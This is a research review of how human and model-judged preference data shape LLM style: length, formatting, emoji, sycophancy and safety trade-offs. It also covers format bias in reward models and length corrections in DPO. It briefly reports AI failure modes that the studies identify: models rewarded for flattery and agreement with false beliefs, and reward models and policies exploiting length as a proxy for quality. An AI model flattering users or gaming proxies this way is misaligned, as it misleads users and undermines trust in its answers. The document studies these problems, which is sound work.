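Averaged across voters, the preference about emoji is weak, but 46% of voters dislike them, and many people on each side feel strongly. Tables also divide voters, with 42% preferring answers without them. Length is less divisive, with only 9% preferring shorter answers. The preference for longer answers also depends on the request. The longer answer's win rate rises from 60% to 66% on prompts that score one standard deviation higher on one of the researchers' measures of prompt content.

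People also favoured longer answers in PRISM, a dataset that researchers collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people in many countries. Participants wrote prompts and rated each answer, from up to four models, on a scale of 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 participants. Among answers to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, the largest association of any feature measured. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower. PRISM's models were instructed to stay under 50 words, so the longer answers that participants favoured were mostly only a sentence or two longer.

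### How far to trust these estimates

Some of the preference for length is probably a preference for content. GLM 5.2 judged whether an answer's claims were true, but not whether the answer covered everything the voter needed. If longer answers are more complete, the estimated effect of length includes the effect of completeness. Chen and colleagues found that PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but did not check whether those answers were correct. Long answers also tend to have more headings and lists, so the effect of any one feature is hard to isolate without an experiment that changes only that feature.

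The 57% figure for accuracy also depends on the judge. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of the answers. The two judges put 81% of the answers in the same band (low, middle or high), but Claude agreed on only 46% of those the first judge had put in the middle band. Random scoring errors would make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. Voters may also miss errors that they would have punished if they had noticed them. In the fitted model, 16% of voters put no weight on accuracy, but it seems more likely that many of them couldn't spot the mistakes, or that the judge was wrong, than that they didn't care.

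Arena voters are volunteers, and people who enjoy testing chatbots may have unusual tastes. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) instead recruited 23,404 paid participants in the United States and Britain, with quotas for age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant talked with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns before comparing them. The study measures how models rank, not tastes for style, so it cannot confirm the figures for emoji or length, but it does show that rankings depend on who votes. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or older.

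The answers also come from old models. PRISM's models date from 2023, and the current version of the benchmark index that Fradkin and colleagues used no longer scores the models in their Arena sample. If newer models make fewer mistakes, more comparisons will be between acceptable answers, and style should decide the outcome more often.

### Why people disagree

InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't show why they disagreed in the other cases. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets that record each annotator's judgment. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2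 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

Three of the researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the reasons for disagreement, allowing several reasons per pair.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
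| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one prompt, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace. One answer was a 356-word discussion of the factors, and the other was a 53-word reply that it depends on the recipient. An annotator could reasonably prefer either. The percentages are rough, because the researchers checked their coding on only 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed with one another only moderately. Still, the researchers attribute far more of the disagreement to style and unclear requests than to errors.

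People who vote against the majority may not always be expressing a settled taste. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to talk to four models side by side. Participants ranked the models and rated each from 0 to 100 in the same sitting, but the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases.

Averaging over several raters reduces such noise. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), 94 people rated pairs of PRISM answers, about half by reading them and half by listening to synthetic speech. Reliability was measured by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when their ratings have nothing in common. It was 0.24 for a single reader and 0.74 for the average of about nine. But lasting differences in taste also lower this statistic, so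 it can't separate taste from carelessness.

People may also judge the same answer differently when they hear it than when they read it. Readers and listeners favoured the same answer for only 53 of 100 prompts, and extra length raised ratings less among listeners. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since many of the paired answers had similar average ratings.

Researchers need repeated judgments from the same person to separate lasting tastes from passing ones, so Chen and colleagues used PRISM's repeated conversations. The weight that participants gave to length averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, and lasting differences between people had a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people consistently prefer shorter answers, the same share as in the Arena estimates. For most features, though, weights varied at least as much between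 one person's conversations as between people. Fradkin and colleagues treated every Arena vote as independent, so some of the variety in their estimates may come from the same person wanting a table in one conversation and a plain sentence in another.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) appears to offer stronger evidence of individual taste, but noise could account for much of the low correlation it reports between personal and overall model rankings. The paper ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 using Elo, a rating system from chess, but only 0.04 using Bradley-Terry. Both methods used the same votes, so tastes cannot explain the difference between them. An average user submitted 59 prompts, which gives each of the 20 models about six appearances. With so few, a model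 can easily win or lose every time, and Bradley-Terry then has no finite estimate.

How often people declare a tie also depends on what they are asked to judge. Participants in the study by Petrova and colleagues declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Most ordinary conversations probably give people little reason to think one model safer than another. A dataset that records only the overall winner would not show that many participants saw no difference in safety.

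### What people say they want

Developers could ask people directly what they prefer. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated the importance of several qualities from 0 to 100. Helpfulness averaged 90, factual accuracy 89 and agreement with the participant's own values 54. They did not rate length.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they had called important. They matched each of seven qualities to a measurable text feature, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". People who gave a quality higher priority did not reward its text feature noticeably more. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

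They then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer, and the average effect rose to 0.93 points. Someone who cared especially about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that other people found creative. Most likely, people did reward what they said they valued, and counting capital letters is a poor way to measure it. This doesn't show that people who value accuracy choose accurate answers, because the second measure relies on what other readers perceived.

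In written feedback after each conversation, at least 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at some point, and 24% asked for longer ones. These figures are rough because the researchers' text-matching rules missed most requests that a human coder found. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. The researchers estimated that someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would be roughly indifferent to length. The relative importance that people gave to the seven qualities did not predict how much weight they gave length. On a settings page, asking "Do you want shorter answers?" is therefore likely to be more useful for setting length than asking how much the user values helpfulness.

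Stated preferences appear stable. Kirk and colleagues showed returning participants the descriptions they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Participants could also edit their descriptions, and fewer than half did. The 92% figure may still overstate stability, because it is easy to agree with something you wrote yourself.

### The value of knowing the user

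If tastes differ, a developer could give different people different answers to the same request. Fradkin and colleagues estimated the possible gain from this using answers from ten models to 4,916 Arena prompts. They drew 1,000 simulated users from their estimated distribution of tastes and compared several routers, which are programs that choose the answer each user receives. The baseline always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average reward. A win rate of 50% against it means no improvement.

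A router that was given all ten answers and chose the best one for the average user won 54% of the time. When it was also given each user's tastes, it won 65%. Much of this gain doesn't require ten different models, since choosing the best of ten answers from Gemini alone, based on each user's tastes, produced about two-thirds of the increase in average reward.

Telling the model what the user likes worked about as well. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as a preference for concise answers or for tables. Gemini's answers with these instructions beat its answers without them 68% of the time. Judged by average tastes, they won only 49% of the time, so the instructions helped the intended user without improving the answers in general. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the choice model counts a link as a benefit whether or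 not it works. If links had no value, the 68% win rate would fall to 61%.

Chen and colleagues found a far smaller benefit from personal information when they predicted which of two PRISM answers a participant had rated higher. A model based on everyone's ratings was right for 65.8% of pairs. The most useful personal information, the participant's requests about features such as length, added only 0.13 percentage points. The participant's other ratings added no more, and demographic information reduced accuracy. Using a better model of everyone's ratings added 1.11 points.

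These results are compatible because they answer different questions. The router that won 65% of the time had exact information about each user's tastes and could compare all ten finished answers. When Fradkin and colleagues had it learn tastes from 40 past choices instead, its win rate fell to 60%. The rate fell to 53% when the router also had to pick one model per user before seeing any answers, and to 51% when it did this with only ten past choices. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations. Chen and colleagues simulated people whose lasting differences were as large as those they had estimated, and found that so few conversations would still give unreliable estimates of individual tastes.

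The measures also differ. A router benefits from picking the best of ten answers, while a prediction test covers every pair, including those where almost everyone agrees. Personal information improves accuracy only when it changes the predicted winner, which happens mainly in close cases. Suppose it correctly reverses the prediction for one pair in ten, and the person has a 52% chance of choosing the new predicted winner in each. Accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points, even with perfect knowledge of that person's tastes.

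The prediction test also used real ratings, but no person voted on the routed or steered answers. The same choice model supplied the simulated users' tastes and scored the results, and it assumed that each user's tastes never change. The 65% and 68% figures are therefore best read as estimates of what a platform could gain if it knew its users very well.

PRISM-X tested personalisation on real people. Kirk and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and used DPO to train one version on everyone's PRISM preferences. A second version also learned a short numerical profile of each participant. A third approach used Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, left their weights unchanged, and described the participant in the prompt, with either demographic details alone or those details plus a summary of past preferences. Participants compared all of these with the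 original model without knowing which was which. The table shows their favourite first answers and the win rate against the original that the researchers' estimates imply.

| Model | Chosen as favourite | Implied win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with individual profiles | 31.8% | 59% |
| DPO on everyone's preferences | 28.5% | 57% |
| Original model | 22.0% | 50% |
| Description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% | 44% |

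Most of the improvement came from training on everyone's pooled preferences. Adding individual profiles raised ratings by only 1.5 points more on a 100-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people share many preferences. They also note that the pooled model may already adapt to people through the topics they choose.

The poor result for prompting contrasts with the 68% that Fradkin and colleagues predicted for Gemini. Gemini was a much stronger model and received direct instructions about style, while the Llama models received a general description of the person. The prompted Llama answers were also shorter, averaging 262 characters in the first turn against 306 for the original. Once the researchers accounted for length, participants were no longer significantly less likely to choose the prompted answers. A fair test of the 68% prediction would ask real users to judge answers written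 under explicit style instructions, which neither study did.

Participants sometimes rewarded traits that were not good for them. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations for several traits, including sycophancy, which means flattery and excessive agreement. With length and the other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, compared with 4.88 points for specificity. Flattery can be a harmless matter of tone, but an answer that agrees with a false belief is not acceptable, even if the user enjoys it.

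### When some answers are unsafe

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preferred answers are also safer, using 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians on MOOVE, a platform for evaluating medical answers. The clinicians compared answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy, with negative scores for misleading or clinically unsafe content.

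The most preferred model, GPT-OSS 120B, received failing scores for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models did not all answer the same questions, so some of the gap may be because GPT-OSS 120B got harder ones.

Looking at individual pairs avoids this problem. In 5,162 pairs, both answers had harmlessness scores from the same clinician. The chosen answer was safer in 54% of them, equally safe in 42% and less safe in 4%. When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they chose the safer answer about 93% of the time, so the title's contrast between preferred and safer is too strong for these pairs. The more serious weakness is that the preference label is the same whether two equally scored answers were both safe or both dangerous.

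Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different qualities predicted the clinicians' choices, using a measure of fit on which 0 means no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together reached 0.55. Length, clarity and completeness, which the researchers call surface features, reached 0.59. But completeness is not always a surface feature, since an answer that omits a drug interaction is both incomplete and dangerous. A clinician who liked an answer overall may also have scored it higher on every quality.

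To address this, the researchers reversed a preference whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, which changed the ranking of models. This corrects the few choices that go against safety but leaves pairs of equally dangerous answers in the data. A developer could use the separate scores more strictly, by first discarding every answer with a failing score and then using preferences only to choose among the rest.

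## What preference data and reward models record

Before training on judgments like the clinicians', a developer has to turn them into preference pairs. How the developer does this limits what a model can learn from the labels, however carefully people vote.

### How developers make pairs

The developer first samples two or more answers to each prompt, from one or more models. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences from its expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that differ between its paired answers, and expressed preferences are the features that predict which answer wins. If every sampled answer to the shipping question is a numbered list, the votes can't show whether customers like lists, however many there are.

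How responses are sampled largely determines what a preference dataset can measure. Contributors to PRISM and to a newer dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, and Movva and colleagues found that they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a contentious topic. Community Alignment's responses came from a single model prompted to write four answers with diverse values. These answers were fairly uniform in style but differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

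Next, a judge compares the answers or scores each one against a rubric. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with about 64,000 prompts, four models answered each prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4 rated every answer on four qualities. The answer with the highest average rating wins.

Developers then usually filter the results. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) kept only the 71,600 pairs of UltraFeedback answers whose scores differed by more than 1.0. If that score is the average of the four ratings, the preferred answer had to lead by more than four points in total. Two correct answers, one written as a sentence and the other as a list, would rarely differ that much, so the filter would remove most such pairs. Filtering this way removes unreliable labels, but it also removes the near-ties that proved useful in the translation experiments.

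### Who judges

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) analysed several open datasets, including the three below.

| Dataset | Judge | Basis for the label | Pairs analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Ratings of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following | 61,000 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | Ratings of the same four qualities | 270,000 |
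| HelpSteer3 | People | Direct comparison of two answers | 22,000 |

The HelpSteer3 figure covers only English prompts on general and scientific topics and excludes ties. The full release, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), includes more tasks and languages.

Style can affect the labels from both language-model judges, even though neither had to rate length, warmth or layout. For example, a judge might rate a list as more helpful than a paragraph with the same content. Asking about specific qualities may weaken this effect. Zhang and colleagues found that chosen answers were on average 13% longer than rejected ones in UltraFeedback, 20% longer in a set of Arena votes, and 36% longer in AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 gives only an overall verdict. But the answers in these datasets came from different models, so the judging method may not explain the whole difference.

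### One label, several explanations

Suppose that 100 people compare these two answers to the shipping question:

- (D) "Sure! Until the parcel leaves our warehouse, just open Orders, select the order and choose Edit address."
- (E) "Customers may change the address at any time before delivery. To do this, open the Orders page, find the order concerned in the list, select it, and then choose the option labelled Edit address."

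Response D is shorter and friendlier than response E. It is also more accurate, because E wrongly promises that customers can change the address after the parcel has left. If 80 of 100 people choose D, the Bradley-Terry margin is ln 4, or about 1.39. If this margin is the sum of separate contributions from accuracy, brevity and friendliness, we can calculate the sum from the vote but not the size of each contribution.

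The table lists four possible explanations for the vote. The last column applies each one to a new pair of answers, one long and accurate, the other short and inaccurate, and neither friendly.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Brevity | Friendliness | Predicted share choosing the accurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Brevity alone | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 20% |
| Friendliness alone | 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 50% |
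| All three equally | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 50% |

A thousand more votes on D and E would make the figure of 1.39 more precise, but all four explanations would still fit. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A reward model trained only on such pairs may learn any of the four, and its accuracy on similar pairs will not show which one it learned.

In the Community Alignment dataset, Movva and colleagues found that answers emphasising environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower than others, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. Judging from the examples, the annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice, such as a lecture on renting clothes given to someone who had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalise sustainability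 even when a user asks about it.

### A pair that isolates conciseness

To find out whether people like brevity, a developer can hold everything else as constant as possible:

- (A) "Yes, until the parcel leaves our warehouse: open Orders, select the order and choose Edit address."
- (F) "Yes, you can change the address until the parcel leaves our warehouse: open the page called Orders, select the order that you want to change and choose the option called Edit address."

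F has 32 words and A has 16. Both are single sentences with the same facts in the same order and a similar tone, so accuracy and friendliness can no longer explain a vote for A. If the shop has already decided it wants concise replies, it can mark A as chosen without asking anyone.

A model could learn from a single pair to avoid the word "called", so the developer needs many pairs with different wording. Some should mark a complete answer as chosen over a shorter one that omits the warehouse condition. Otherwise the model may learn to save words by dropping warnings. F is longer only because it uses more words to say the same thing, so a vote against it doesn't show that customers would object to an extra sentence about, say, what to do if the parcel has already left.

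### What audits of datasets found

An audit looks for features that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Movva and colleagues did this for seven datasets without deciding in advance which features to look for. They represented each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learned to reconstruct each difference from about four of 32 features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers kept only descriptions that also fitted pairs the language model had not seen. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's predicted win rate with length held constant.

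The study excluded prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, so style could matter more. The table gives some of the results, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 mixture | Coherent, structured instructions, such as lists or steps | +27 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | Serious tone, without humour | −12 |
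| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Structured formatting raised the predicted win rate in most of the datasets, but other preferences conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes, for example, raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. Developers often combine such datasets, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

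These features correlate with the votes but may not be what the voters cared about. They are also incomplete. On average, predictions based on them improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model's did. Different audit methods can also find different features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses a language model to propose candidate principles that might explain the preference pairs. Movva and colleagues compared ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their own method, 43 helped predict the votes, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI, which tended to find broader principles, such as answering directly, and missed the preference for formatting on Arena.

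Zamaraeva and colleagues studied contrasts such as "rather than". They found the phrase about seven times as often in 2026 papers on language technology as in 2019 papers, and asked whether preference data might be responsible. Among answers of the same length, those containing the phrase had 24% higher odds of being chosen in HelpSteer3, where the judges were human. Where the judges were language models, the odds were 9% higher in the Tülu 3 mixture and almost no different in UltraFeedback. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with the phrase would win about 55% of the time in HelpSteer3, 52% in Tülu 3 and 50% in UltraFeedback. The human judges therefore favored the phrase more than the language models did, although answers that contain it may also be better in other ways.

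Instructions given to the answering models can affect a dataset's style before anyone judges the answers. UltraFeedback's developers randomly instructed models to be, for example, helpful or honest. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of using "rather than" by 15% and lowered the odds of using "not only ... but" by 32%. Because the instructions were assigned at random, Zamaraeva and colleagues could attribute these differences to them. A judge who favours the honest answers will also slightly favour their phrasing.

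### Format bias in reward models

A researcher can test a reward model by changing one feature of an answer and seeing whether the score changes. For each format they studied, Zhang and colleagues made 200 pairs by taking answers with that format and removing only the formatting. An unbiased reward model should give the higher score to the formatted version in about 50% of pairs, counting ties as half a win.

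| Scorer | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% |

All four favoured bold text, but GPT-4 Turbo usually favoured emoji and FsfairX usually penalised them. A developer who replaces one scorer with another may therefore unintentionally change the style of the model's responses. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several known biases, had a stronger bias towards lists than the original.

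These win rates show the direction of a bias but not its size. If a reward model added 0.01 to the score of every answer with bold text, the bold version would win 100% of the time. At β = 0.1, a margin of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the bold version by only 1.1 at the theoretical optimum, while a margin of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000.

Zamaraeva and colleagues measured the size of the margins. They took 424 sentences from research papers and deleted the clause beginning with "rather than" from each. Four reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family scored the original higher than the shortened version in 76% to 89% of cases. To control for length, the researchers also tried replacing the deleted clause with one of the same length that drew no contrast. The replacement restored 54% to 70% of the average score lost through deletion, but the original still scored higher than the replacement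 about 70% of the time. Because each sentence had only one replacement, that remaining preference could be for the contrast or for the information in the deleted clause.

### How much biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately created format bias. They removed every example with the tested format from their UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It favoured lists in 51% of the test pairs. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without one. When these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the rate rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. For bold text, a 0.7% share raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

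These figures are alarming for anyone who buys preference data, but the experiment made the bias unusually easy to learn. The added pairs were almost the only evidence about lists in the dataset, and they all had the same bias. In an ordinary dataset, where lists appear in both chosen and rejected answers, 100 biased pairs would probably have less effect.

Deleting all examples with lists or bold text removed 57% of the pairs and lowered the reward model's accuracy on every category of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that gives each answer a quality score and a format score. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the labels and penalizes correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. The developer can then discard the format score. The method reduced the win rate for bold text from 89% to 50.5% and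 for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy on most categories and an improvement in reasoning. However, it assumes that formatting and quality are unrelated, which may be wrong for recipes or installation instructions, where a list can make the answer better.

### Testing whether a scorer treats correct answers alike

The rainbow question is one of 102 prompts in the Ties part of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues score this part by combining two checks. The first is whether correct answers rank above wrong ones, and the second is whether the gap in scores between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

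The table applies the checks to two invented reward models. The gap is the lowest correct score minus the highest wrong score, and the spread is the highest correct score minus the lowest correct score.

| | Violet | Red | Green | Brown (wrong) | Black (wrong) | Gap | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

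Both models score every correct colour above every wrong one. Only Model 1 passes the second check, because its gap of 1.8 is larger than its spread of 0.5. At β = 1, optimal training against Model 2 would multiply the odds of violet over green by 33 but the odds of green over brown by only 1.6, so it would promote violet much more than it would discourage mistakes. With Model 1, the corresponding factors are 1.6 and 6.

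Passing the test does not guarantee variety. The test compares the gap with the spread, so a scorer with any spread above zero can pass if its gap is large enough. At β = 0.1, even Model 1's small spread would multiply the odds of violet over green by about 148.

The leading models that Malik and colleagues listed in 2025 scored between 67.2 and 90.6 out of 100 on Ties. Two versions of LMUnit, which uses a language model as a judge, scored highest. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model across all six parts of the benchmark, scored 81.2. According to Malik and colleagues, language models that rate answers from 1 to 10 often give several answers the same rating. This may help them on Ties, since a judge that gives every correct colour a 9 has zero spread among its ratings of correct answers.

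### From a dataset or scorer to a trained model

Auditing a preference dataset can show which features vary between responses and which are associated with winning. Changing the data and training again gives stronger evidence that the labels affect the reward model. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters often chose harmful answers over refusals, and a reward model trained on the votes scored 8.9% on safety tests where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest signs of this pattern, a newly trained reward model scored 46.2%, so those labels had evidently affected the first model.

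Yet the same pairs can produce quite different reward models depending on the starting language model, and auditing the pairs alone would not reveal this difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of similar size on one combined set of pairs, starting from different language models. The best one built from Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint scored 60.6 on Ties, and the best one built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 87.6. Reward models also tended to rank answers from their own starting model higher than other reward models did.

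A reward model's benchmark score also doesn't reliably predict how well a language model trained with it will perform. Malik and colleagues used reinforcement learning with 17 reward models to train Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint, which had averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Nine of the reward models had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, but the language models trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, about 73, produced a language model that averaged only 54.5. That reward model had started from a different language model than the one being trained, and Malik and colleagues found that such mismatches led to much worse results. None of the tasks measured variety among correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether a reward model with a good Ties score helps preserve that variety.

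A preference in the data may not appear in the trained model. At β = 0.1, the theoretical optimum would turn the Tülu 3 mixture's 9% increase in odds for "rather than" into a factor of about 2.4. To look for such a rise, Zamaraeva and colleagues had three checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The phrase appeared in 14 of 91 usable first drafts after SFT, 18 of 91 after preference optimisation and 16 of 91 after the final stage, RLVR. With so few drafts, a modest increase could have gone unnoticed, and writing a research paper is unlike most of the tasks in the preference data.

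## Training experiments on length, tone and format

Length is the easiest style feature to measure before and after training, and researchers noticed early that preference optimisation made answers longer. They have run fewer experiments on tone, and it is harder to tell from these whether a change in style also changed what the answers claimed.

### How much of the measured gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with the classic form of RLHF on three kinds of preferences. These were human judgments of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated labels for conversations (RLCD). The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

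The reward model's scores rose as well. To see how much of the rise came from length, the researchers sorted the answers from before and after RLHF into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. If RLHF had improved the answers in other ways, a 150-token answer written after training should outscore one of the same length written before it. The gain within bands was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where the SFT answers were already near the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%.

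The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. An answer of the target length, 156 tokens on WebGPT, scored 1 point, and an answer half as long scored 0.5. Language models, used in place of human judges, compared the resulting model's answers with the SFT model's.

| Win rate against the SFT model | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
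| RLHF with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The last row is evidence that the judges did not simply like long answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens but won less often than answers from the length-trained model, which averaged 118. Training for length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding such as repetition, so the model has to fill the extra space with more description.

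Some of the extra length made little difference to the judges. When the researchers rescaled the reward scores during training on WebGPT, answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230, and the judges still preferred them to standard RLHF answers 49% of the time. The same change on RLCD shortened answers from 94 tokens to 82, but the judges preferred them only 41% of the time. No single fix worked on all three datasets.

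The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward models. Balancing the WebGPT pairs, so that longer answers were chosen no more often than shorter ones, removed the correlation between score and length. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original reward model had apparently learned mostly to prefer longer answers.

### Correcting for length in DPO

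DPO has no separate reward model, but it can lengthen answers too. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers, which is consistent with the theory.

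Their correction subtracts a penalty α from the reward for every token. Carrying this penalty through the derivation of DPO adds a length term to the margin $m$ inside the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha(|w| - |l|)\big)$$

Here $|w|$ and $|l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens. If the chosen answer is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the vote, so the model learns less from the pair than it would if the chosen answer were shorter.

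Suppose that 60 of 100 people prefer the warm paragraph, C, to the single sentence, A, and that C has 50 tokens and A has 20. The target margin in ordinary DPO is then 0.41, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of C over A by 58. With α = 0.01, one of the values that Park and colleagues used, the length term is 0.3, which leaves a margin of 0.11 to learn and multiplies the odds by 2.9. Since the SFT model writes 25 paragraphs like C for every 20 sentences like A, the optimal model would write about 72 paragraphs per sentence without the length term and 3.6 with it.

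At α = 0.02, the length term is 0.6, which is larger than the entire effect of the votes. The model would then write the paragraph only about once for every six times it writes the sentence, although most people preferred the paragraph. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much of the preference for a longer answer to ignore, and the votes alone can't determine that.

With GPT-4 as judge, the correction made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in win rate on either task. Its advantage was clearer when the models being compared gave answers of the same average length. A model trained with the correction at a low β had win rates close to 20% better on dialogue and close to 15% better on summaries than a model kept to the same length by a β of 0.5 instead. A high β also shortens answers, but only by limiting every other change made in training too.

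Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, took a different approach. Their loss drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|w|}\log\pi_\theta(w) - \frac{\beta}{|l|}\log\pi_\theta(l) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant γ is a target for how far the chosen answer should lead. Dividing by length matters because every token's log-probability is negative or zero, so longer answers usually have lower totals. Suppose that A's 20 tokens average −0.8, for a total of −16, and C's 50 tokens average −0.6, for a total of −30. If C is the chosen answer and the reward is the total, training must close a gap of 14 before C is level with A. If the reward uses averages, C already leads by 0.2. At β = 2 this is a margin of 0.4, so with γ = 1 training would still favour C, but C would start ahead of A instead of well behind.

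When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length, their models began to write long, repetitive text. AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers, fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another.

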